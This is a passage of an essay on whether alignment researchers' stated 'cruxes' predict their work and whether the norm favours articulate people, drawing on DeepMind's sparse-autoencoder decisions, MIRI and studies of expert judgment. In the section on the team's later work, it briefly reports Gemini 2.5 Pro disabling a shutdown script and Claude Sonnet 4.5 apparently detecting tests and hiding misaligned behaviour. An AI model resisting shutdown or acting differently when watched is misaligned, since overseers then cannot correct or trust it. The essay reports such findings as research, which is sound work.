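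The standard method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The team expected that a classifier using only a few latents would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 that came from different sources and included new jailbreaks.

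The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers with a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. Those with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

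Sparse autoencoders did help the team find one flaw in the data. A latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar flaws before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

Smith and colleagues cut back fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, but wrote that the probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had found negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. The few successes seemed narrow, and the autoencoders had known technical faults. The team thought good uses would be easier to find if the technique were a big step forward.

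The decision looks much more like Lewis's picture of a belief with many supports, since no single experiment was a crux. Suppose you start at even odds that a technique will transform a field, and that each failure is twice as likely if it won't. One failure lowers your credence to 33%, which might not change what you do. Four independent failures lower it to about 6%. The real failures were not fully independent, though, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote one of the parallel studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It is hard to accuse that study's team of looking for failure. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong simple method to compare against.

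### Who disagreed

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the experiment had tested the right belief. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder, which separated every concept cleanly and missed none, might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts, and that a failure there should lower your opinion of interpretability in general at least as much as your opinion of sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this in their post, saying they were now much less sure that an ideal autoencoder should outperform a probe.

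A member of the team replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so failing to detect it counts against the technique whatever the explanation. The same person said that the probing work was only one factor in the decision, though a more emotionally salient one, and that colleagues who made the same decision disagreed about how much weight it deserved.

The exchange uncovered a reason for the disagreement. Marks realised that many people had valued sparse autoencoders as a step towards an accurate account of everything in a model, and he agreed that those people should change their minds a lot. He had never expected a complete account, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already help, so the same results mattered much less to him.

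Some researchers, including agarriga in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, thought the change of mood was an overcorrection. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) offered a way to reconcile the evidence by arguing that sparse autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for but poor at acting on concepts people already know. Nanda's team reached much the same view by December.

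By then the team had also given up the larger goal of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that real understanding is more likely to remain valid for future AI, and that the work is making measurable progress. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team had since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models it had built to be easier to understand. He also reported that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest available measures. He concluded that the field should value rigour more, though a critic might conclude that it should stop. He and Nanda's team agree on most of the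 facts but disagree about how long to wait.

### What the team did next

The team's later work mostly fits what it said it had come to believe. To investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and tried different instructions. The cause was apparently confusion about whether finishing the task took priority, and the model always complied once the instructions gave shutdown priority. The researchers ended the investigation there, without using any tools to examine the model's internals.

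But in December 2025 the team also released a large new collection of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a collection that covers every layer of all ten models in the Gemma 3 family, and Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. The announcement repeats that fundamental research on the technique is no longer a priority and presents the release as a tool for other people. This is consistent with the March decision, which had kept sparse autoencoders as a tool. But anyone who judged the team's beliefs only by the computing resources it used might have concluded that they hadn't changed.

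The reasons for the wider change are harder to separate. Google DeepMind cites disappointing progress, but also says that newer models show behaviour worth studying that earlier ones didn't. For example, Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model could detect that it was being tested. When researchers calculated a direction in its activations from one pair of prompts and subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this very simple method, although the DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that they would make such work easier.

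The December post has a section on which beliefs are "load-bearing", and it is unusually clear about what is *not* a crux. It says the team would use roughly the same approach if it had different goals or if AGI were 20 years away, and that the Sonnet example isn't a crux either. But readers have to guess what would make the team return to reverse-engineering. The March post does give conditions for returning to sparse autoencoders: an important and tractable new direction, or significant progress on the core problems. Neither condition has a threshold, so two people could easily disagree about whether it has been met.

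### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI has changed course several times, with less public evidence each time. In 2016 it announced a machine learning agenda to run alongside agent foundations. It largely set the new agenda aside the following year, after several of the researchers most interested in it had left or gone on leave, which isn't evidence that the agenda was wrong.

In 2018 Soares described a newer programme, which MIRI had begun in 2017 to look for a way of building AI that would be easier to understand than current methods. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the programme had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it MIRI's main effort. Because MIRI had kept most of the work private, outsiders couldn't judge whether the evidence justified stopping, or whether MIRI should have stopped sooner.

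In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and in 2023 the public and policymakers had been more willing to listen than it expected. Either reason could have been enough for MIRI to change its priorities. If the pessimism was decisive, MIRI acted on a belief that critics such as Shah had identified years before. But the new audience may have been decisive, in which case the announcement is little evidence of what MIRI thought of its research.

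When asked where good philosophy or careful reasoning about consequences had helped the world, one commenter on the DeepMind post gave several examples, including MIRI's changing its strategy in response to evidence and arguments, "albeit too slowly". Without a crux written down in advance, it is hard to say what "too slowly" means, because nobody can tell when MIRI should have changed its strategy.

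### A before-and-after test

These cases suggest that crux statements can be checked for accuracy by comparing the crux a researcher stated with the evidence that later arrived and the work the researcher then did. The statement has to be dated and made before the evidence arrives. Smith and colleagues published their prediction together with the result that refuted it, so readers have to take their word for what they expected, although they had no obvious motive to invent a failed prediction.

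A mismatch between a researcher's stated crux and what they do can arise in three ways, which call for different remedies. For example, someone might check on Ruth a year after she said that two independent failures would lower her credence in her crux from 60% to about 11%, and that she would then switch to testing.

| Ruth's credence in her crux | The plan she thinks best | Her actual work | What probably happened |
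|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Testing | Testing | The statement was accurate |
| 11% | Interpretability | Interpretability | She had named the wrong belief |
| 11% | Testing | Interpretability | Her belief changed but her work didn't |
| 60% | Interpretability | Testing | Her work changed for another reason |

Someone who looked only at Ruth's work couldn't tell the second row from the third. If she named the wrong belief, she needs to look again for her actual crux, which may be her colleagues' experience after all. If she now prefers testing but has promised a funder another year of interpretability, the funder could release her. The last row might mean that her team lost access to models' internals, in which case it would be a mistake to credit her published crux with changing her mind.

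The alignment cases include something like each failure. Critics named realism about rationality as Demski's crux, but he rejected it as his crux, so anyone who used that belief to predict his work would have been relying on the wrong one. Shlegeris moved towards Christiano's views but stayed at MIRI, where his skills fitted better, so a belief can change without the work changing, and this need not be a mistake. MIRI's machine-learning agenda ended at least partly because particular people had left.

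Another decision at Google DeepMind comes closer to the first row. The company's researchers had hoped that a better understanding of how models learn would make AI safer. Shah and colleagues report that one such project succeeded scientifically, explaining a puzzling effect in training and correctly predicting several new ones, but that the hoped-for safety benefits mostly hadn't appeared. They decided not to invest more. The belief that seems to have mattered was about the work's usefulness. As with sparse autoencoders, though, the account of their hopes was given afterwards.

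A study of whether stated cruxes guide research would need to follow many agendas, including those whose cruxes survived. If half of all researchers change direction within two years anyway, a change after a failed crux is weak evidence that the crux caused it. Published reversals are also an unusual sample. "Most people pivot quietly," wrote one reader who thanked Nanda for his post, and the researchers who explain a change in public may be those who already knew their reasons best.

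### Whether incomplete cruxes are still worth writing down

Defenders of crux-stating can accept most of this and reply that an incomplete statement is better than none. Nanda's team learned from its probing experiment partly because it had made a definite prediction and got it wrong. Researchers can be surprised when a crux they wrote down turns out to be wrong, but they can easily revise an unwritten one without noticing. People who don't notice a swapped photograph may also miss a change since last year in their reason for an agenda, which they could see from a dated note.

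Stating cruxes has a drawback if people come to believe whatever they have written. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers to political questions and later asked the questions again. Participants' attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift persisted a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had also been asked to give arguments for the answers. A researcher who invents a respectable crux for a grant application and defends it for a year may end up holding it sincerely. The stated crux would then match the actual one, but only because the researcher had changed their mind by writing and defending it.

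Writing cruxes down may also favour research whose benefits are easy to state. Ngo raised this concern in a comment on Nanda's post. He thinks reasoning about impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Google DeepMind accepts that this might be true and says members of its team disagree about how much undirected research to support. It expects researchers to do plenty of such work anyway because they enjoy it. If Ngo is right, a funder who rejected every applicant without a clear crux would lose some of the most valuable projects. The funder could instead ask for cruxes but set aside money for applicants who had none.

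On balance, the reply succeeds for statements that make a prediction but is weak for statements that only explain. A researcher who writes "I work on this because understanding models is essential" can defend the statement but has no way to check it. "I expect this method to beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts" could be shown to be wrong within a month, and it is useful even if the researcher doesn't know why they chose the field.

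The team now uses a small version of this in its projects. Before settling on a test task, its researchers are supposed to ask whether success would make them believe they were closer to their larger goal, and to pick another task if it wouldn't. For exploratory work, they aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything they can test. Both habits require much less self-knowledge than naming the belief behind a whole career. But the post doesn't include a requirement to publish the answers, so outsiders can't compare them with what the researchers do next.

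## Whether the norm favours people who argue well

The checks that Nanda's team makes on its own projects don't have to impress anybody. A crux statement that funders and possible recruits will read does, so it may help people who write persuasively more than people who choose problems well. As an argument, the charge goes like this:

1. Skill at stating reasons is different from skill at choosing research problems.
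2. Assessors can see how well someone states reasons more easily than how well they choose problems.
3. A norm of stating cruxes publicly therefore moves money and standing towards articulate people, and towards agendas that are easy to defend.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Different skills can still tend to occur in the same people, and if these two do, a funder who rewarded good explanations would also reward good choices. Even if the norm favours articulate people, it could still be fairer than whatever funders would use without it.

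### Whether good explainers are good choosers

Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment researchers who explain their agendas well also choose better ones. The nearest evidence comes from much simpler tasks. In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) tested advice about a word game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people first played six rounds and wrote down tips. More than 2,000 others then played, some with tips from a randomly chosen adviser. The tips helped, but those from the best players helped no more than anyone else's. An experiment with darts had a similar result.

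People who received tips from top players thought they had benefited more, although they didn't know who had written them. Two assistants rated the tips for seven qualities, including how articulate and how authoritative they were. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful readers found the tips, and it had no relation to how much the tips actually helped. So performing and explaining do look like separate skills here, but readers were biased towards tips with more suggestions, whereas the charge against the norm is that it favours people who argue well. A funder might care less about Ruth's prose than about her having listed twelve cruxes and Daniel only one, even if his choice depends on that one. However, word games and darts are very different from research, and the tips explained how to play a game, not why someone had chosen to play it.

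Evidence from a labour market points the other way. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied short coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a written proposal with each bid. Before AI could write the proposals, employers preferred ones that addressed the particular job. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. This preference made sense because workers who sent tailored proposals were more likely to complete the job successfully. Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between how tailored the proposals were and how able the workers were. The exact figure deserves some caution because their economic model assumes that abler workers find such proposals easier to produce.

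Tailoring an application shows that somebody read the job description and thought about it, which doesn't require eloquence. Ruth's full statement differs from her vague sentence about "whether interpretability scales" in much the same way, so a funder who preferred the full statement would not be rewarding style.

Even promotional writing may accompany good research. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) reports that funded grants with more promotional wording led to slightly more papers, and to papers in more heavily cited journals. But journal editors may be as susceptible to promotion as funders are, so the same people may have succeeded with both by promoting their work well.

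MATS has tried to measure judgment about research directly. Applicants to its summer 2026 programme could take an exercise in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the results of 393 applicants with a composite score for their research skills, technical ability and soft skills. The correlation was 0.03, so judging a research direction seems to be nearly separate from the other qualities MATS looks for. But MATS had already used the composite to decide who got that far, and such selection tends to shrink correlations. Each score was only a modest guide to which applicants the mentors would rank. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one would have the higher exercise score about 63% of the time and the higher composite about 62% of the time. MATS hasn't compared either score with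 the quality of people's later research.

### How well experts judge proposals

Assessors would have little reason to rely on fluency if they could see directly which research was worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 research proposals written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others. When they worked alone, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

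Baig and colleagues also report a much higher accuracy for human experts, 77%. This comes from 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident after the discussion. Scores from other researchers, who hadn't taken part in that discussion, implied the same preference 77% of the time, while the best AI model chose the same proposal 60% of the time. The 77% therefore measures how often other researchers agree with one who is sure that one proposal is clearly better.

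Nobody compared the scores with the results of any research, so the figure does not measure how often experts pick research that succeeds. The ten researchers came from MATS and one research centre, and may share the same fashions. A commenter under the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and thought this too little to form a considered opinion.

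TASTE also can't show whether good writing sways assessors. One model wrote every proposal, so the prose was probably about equally polished, and there was no author to impress the researchers. But if experts' judgments of substance are as noisy as the 53% suggests, anything else they notice about an application can influence the decision more.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both had found the text confusing. Clearer writing would have prevented some of these misunderstandings, and it doesn't seem unfair to reward it for that. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Stating their cruxes and credences would at least make these disagreements explicit. Another 21% of disagreements arose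 because the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which a crux statement would do less to clarify.

### Hearing from one side

A published crux statement usually comes from one person, who wants readers to believe it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested how well people judge in a similar position by asking 68 people whether various claims about COVID-19 were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

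Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard the lone advocate. The 60.0% combines accuracy of about 84% when the advocate argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood, as calculated from the paper's breakdown. Accuracy had started at a little over 60% in both cases, so the advocate was about equally persuasive in either direction.

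On these figures, hearing one advocate would be better than hearing a debate if advocates were right more than about 70% of the time. Claims that a particular agenda will make advanced AI safe are surely right much less often than that, so a funder who reads only the applicant's case would probably judge better after hearing from an opponent too.

Debate had an advantage of about 15 percentage points among judges who accepted mainstream views on COVID-19, but its advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant. The debaters were also two copies of the same model, so they were equally articulate. If a funder invited Ruth and Daniel to debate, the better speaker might win, and articulate people would gain even more than they do from written statements. An exchange in writing may be safer. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment on crux-finding, an AI judge did better after reading two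 separate arguments than after reading a debate.

Ruth's full crux statement also differs from the lone advocate's case because it names an experiment that would count against her view. GPT-4o, as the lone advocate, had to defend the answer it was given, and the task gave it no reason to tell the judge what would prove that answer wrong. The theory of change that most funders ask for is closer to the lone advocate's case.

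### Reasoning as persuasion

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and for judging their attempts at persuasion. This would explain why people easily find reasons for their own side and rarely look hard for reasons against it. If they are right, a researcher who works alone to write out cruxes is using reasoning in the situation where it works worst. The result will tend to be a defence of the agenda, however sincerely the researcher tries to be neutral. This bias is in addition to the errors people make in reporting their own reasons.

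The theory gives more reason for hope about groups, because people are much more demanding of other people's arguments than of their own. Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) showed this with a version of the choice-blindness trick. People gave reasons for their answers to some logical problems and later evaluated what they took to be another person's answer and reasons, which were sometimes their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own arguments, and they were more likely to do so when their answer was wrong.

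Mercier and Sperber therefore expect a group to reason well if its members disagree and all want the right answer. One of their main examples is a puzzle about which of four cards you must turn over to test a rule. About one person in ten solves it alone, but most small groups solve it.

Once somebody solves the card puzzle, the others can see that the solution is right, which isn't the case with alignment agendas. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested discussion on questions that are harder to settle immediately. They asked 123 specialists in subjects such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity to estimate facts in their own fields. The specialists then saw one another's estimates, discussed most of them, and answered again. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops.

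Discussion helped the researchers in TASTE less. Across all their judgments, agreement with people outside the discussion fell from 53% before it to 49% after. Agreement rose only for judgments they held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Less agreement doesn't necessarily mean less accuracy, but the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned experts also barely converged in eight weeks. Discussion seems to help most when participants can recognise a right answer or when one of them knows a relevant fact, which is another reason to prefer specific cruxes.

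If Mercier and Sperber are right, a published statement is most useful when somebody answers it, because people are better at evaluating other people's arguments than at producing their own. Shah's comment on Shlegeris's list is such a reply, and it took Shah far less effort than a debate would have.

### When AI can write the statement

Fluent prose used to take effort, which is partly why readers could use it to judge an author. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024, and estimated from the abstracts which ones AI had helped to write. Among papers written without AI, those in more complex language were more likely to get into a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning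 conference, followed the same pattern. The detection method is imperfect, and the data end well before the current generation of models.

This partly helps people who write badly. If anyone can get a clear statement with almost no effort, Daniel needn't lose to Ruth because of his prose. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists posted more papers after they started using AI. The increase was greatest for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43% to 89% depending on the archive. Many of them had presumably found it hard to write in English.

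Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers could instead fall back on authors' pedigree and institutions. Employers on Freelancer.com did something similar after the site gave some workers a tool that wrote tailored cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%. They note that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

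Hiring without informative proposals may not help employers find good workers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. When they simulated the same market without informative proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

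Funders of alignment research face the same problem, because an AI model can easily produce a crux statement with a precise belief, a credence and two suitable experiments. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI on its research exercise. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average for applicants who received the top grade. Mentors ranked only three of the 24, apparently because they knew about the misuse. They would have had no such warning about applicants who hid it better.

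STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a different remedy. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the increase to AI tools that let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they must put their names to the paper, agree to its public posting, submit no more than five papers, and record a video in which at least one of them explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the key ideas and the main difficulties. Only the people reviewing the paper can see the video.

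A video is better evidence than prose that an author understands the work, but articulate authors still have an advantage. STOC tells authors that production quality won't count, but it lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A nervous speaker, or someone presenting in a third language, could lose to a glib one. Understanding a proof also doesn't show that the author chose an important problem. STOC describes the rules as experiments and won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to say how well the rules work.

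ICLR relies more openly on track record. For its 2027 conference, authors who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit one paper each, while all other authors may submit up to 20 each.

### The case for the norm

Defenders of crux-stating have a good reply to much of this. An ordinary persuasive essay gives readers reasons to agree, while a crux statement also gives them a way to show that the author is wrong. Eloquence is little use once the evidence is in. For example, good writing could not have changed the scores in Smith and colleagues' probing experiment.

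A statement can also be short and plain. Ruth's is about 70 words and doesn't require a talent for writing. If funders set a low word limit, they would remove the temptation to impress them with a long list.

This reply works much better for full statements than for partial ones. The less a statement commits its author to, the more its effect depends on how well it is written. A skilled writer can also choose a crux that sounds bold but can't be tested for years. The charge is therefore largely right about theories of change and vague cruxes, which researchers usually write.

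Defenders can also point out that if researchers didn't state their reasons, funders would often rely on reputation. Burgman and colleagues give grounds for doubting that reputation is a good guide. Before answering any questions, the specialists in their study rated how well they expected one another to do. These ratings agreed closely with people's ratings of themselves, even in groups where most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. But no correlation between the ratings and accuracy was statistically significant.

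In five of the six workshops, the better-regarded specialists were at least slightly more accurate after discussion, and groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to rule out a modest link between reputation and accuracy. The questions were also about facts, so the results may not apply to choices of research. Still, people who worry that stating cruxes rewards the wrong skill should worry at least as much about relying on reputation, which a newcomer can't acquire by writing a clear page.

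The last part of the charge, that the norm affects funding, is the hardest to test. Nobody seems to have compared how well alignment researchers write with how much funding they receive or how their research turns out. Single cases can support either side. Dewey, for instance, never managed to write a convincing argument for agent foundations, and was ambivalent about funding its growth. A valuable agenda may have lost money because its supporters couldn't explain it, or it may have been hard to explain because the case for it was weak. MIRI's later pessimism about getting results in time fits the second explanation slightly better, but it doesn't show that the ideas were wrong.

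### Four ways to change the norm

A funder could ask for predictions and ignore the arguments. Ruth would put 60% on their claim about hidden objectives, and Daniel 20%. Neither would gain much from writing well or having AI write the predictions, since that wouldn't make them come true. But the funder would lose the reasons behind the predictions, so nobody could do what Shah did for Shlegeris, or point out, as Marks did, that an experiment had tested the wrong belief.

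Predictions are also a slow way to find out who has good judgment. Ruth gives the discovery three times the probability that Daniel does, and he gives its not happening twice the probability that she does. A funder who began with no opinion about which of them was the better judge should end up only 75% confident in Ruth if the discovery happens, or 67% confident in Daniel if it doesn't. Someone whose agenda will produce nothing observable for ten years would also have few predictions to submit, so relying on predictions could replace a bias towards agendas that are easy to defend with one towards those that are easy to score.

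Researchers could instead state their cruxes privately to a funder, much as people who submit papers to STOC explain them only to reviewers. People at AI companies might speak more frankly, and nobody would gain a public following by writing well. But because the only reader would be the funder, researchers would have a strong reason to name a respectable crux rather than their real one. The funder would also hear only one side, as Rahman and colleagues' judges did when they had only one advocate.

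To reduce that problem, the funder could remove the applicant's name and send the statement to someone working on a rival agenda, who would write a page in reply. In a small field, the rival might well guess who the applicant was and learn about unpublished plans. Other researchers would learn nothing from the exchange unless the funder published it later, for example when the grant ended. Applicants who knew from the start that it would be published would be somewhat less frank.

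An interviewer could also draft the cruxes and let the researcher correct them. This answers the charge most directly, because applicants wouldn't have to write anything, and statements drafted by one interviewer would all have much the same style. It also fits the finding that people detected far more swapped photographs after a skilled interviewer had helped them describe their choices. Talking well might still help, but a good interviewer, unlike a reader, can ask again when an answer is unclear.

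At two hours each, interviewing all of the 800 or so people who applied to AISI's alignment programme would have taken about 1,600 hours, most of a working year for one person. Interviewing only the shortlist would have taken about 200 hours, but wouldn't have helped anyone rejected because of a poor first draft. Researchers may also accept a plausible crux that was the interviewer's idea, since people often accept and defend choices they never made. An interviewer who favours interpretability might unintentionally give Ruth a stronger statement than Daniel. AI could do the interviews without taking up so much staff time, but Reber and colleagues found that a model was poor at predicting even where its own forecasts would disagree.

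A funder could also set aside some money for which nobody has to state reasons. If it gave this money to people with good records, it would be relying on reputation again. It could instead draw lots among proposals that pass a basic check, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done for its Explorer Grants. A lottery gives no advantage to eloquence or status, and it might protect the kind of research that Ngo worries about, whose benefits nobody can state in advance. Choosing by lottery loses little if reviewers can't tell which proposals are better, which was nearly true of the researchers in TASTE when they worked alone. But Baig and colleagues had already filtered out weaker proposals, and a lottery among unfiltered applications would fund more bad ones.

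The funder would also find it harder to learn from failures, since there would be no stated belief to compare with the results, and this is a reason to keep the share small. But a lottery could help to test the norm. A funder could randomly divide its applications into two groups, choose from one on the basis of stated cruxes, and draw lots in the other. It could then compare the projects a few years later to get the first direct evidence on whether stated cruxes lead to better choices of research. It would need many projects and would have to decide beforehand what counted as a good result.
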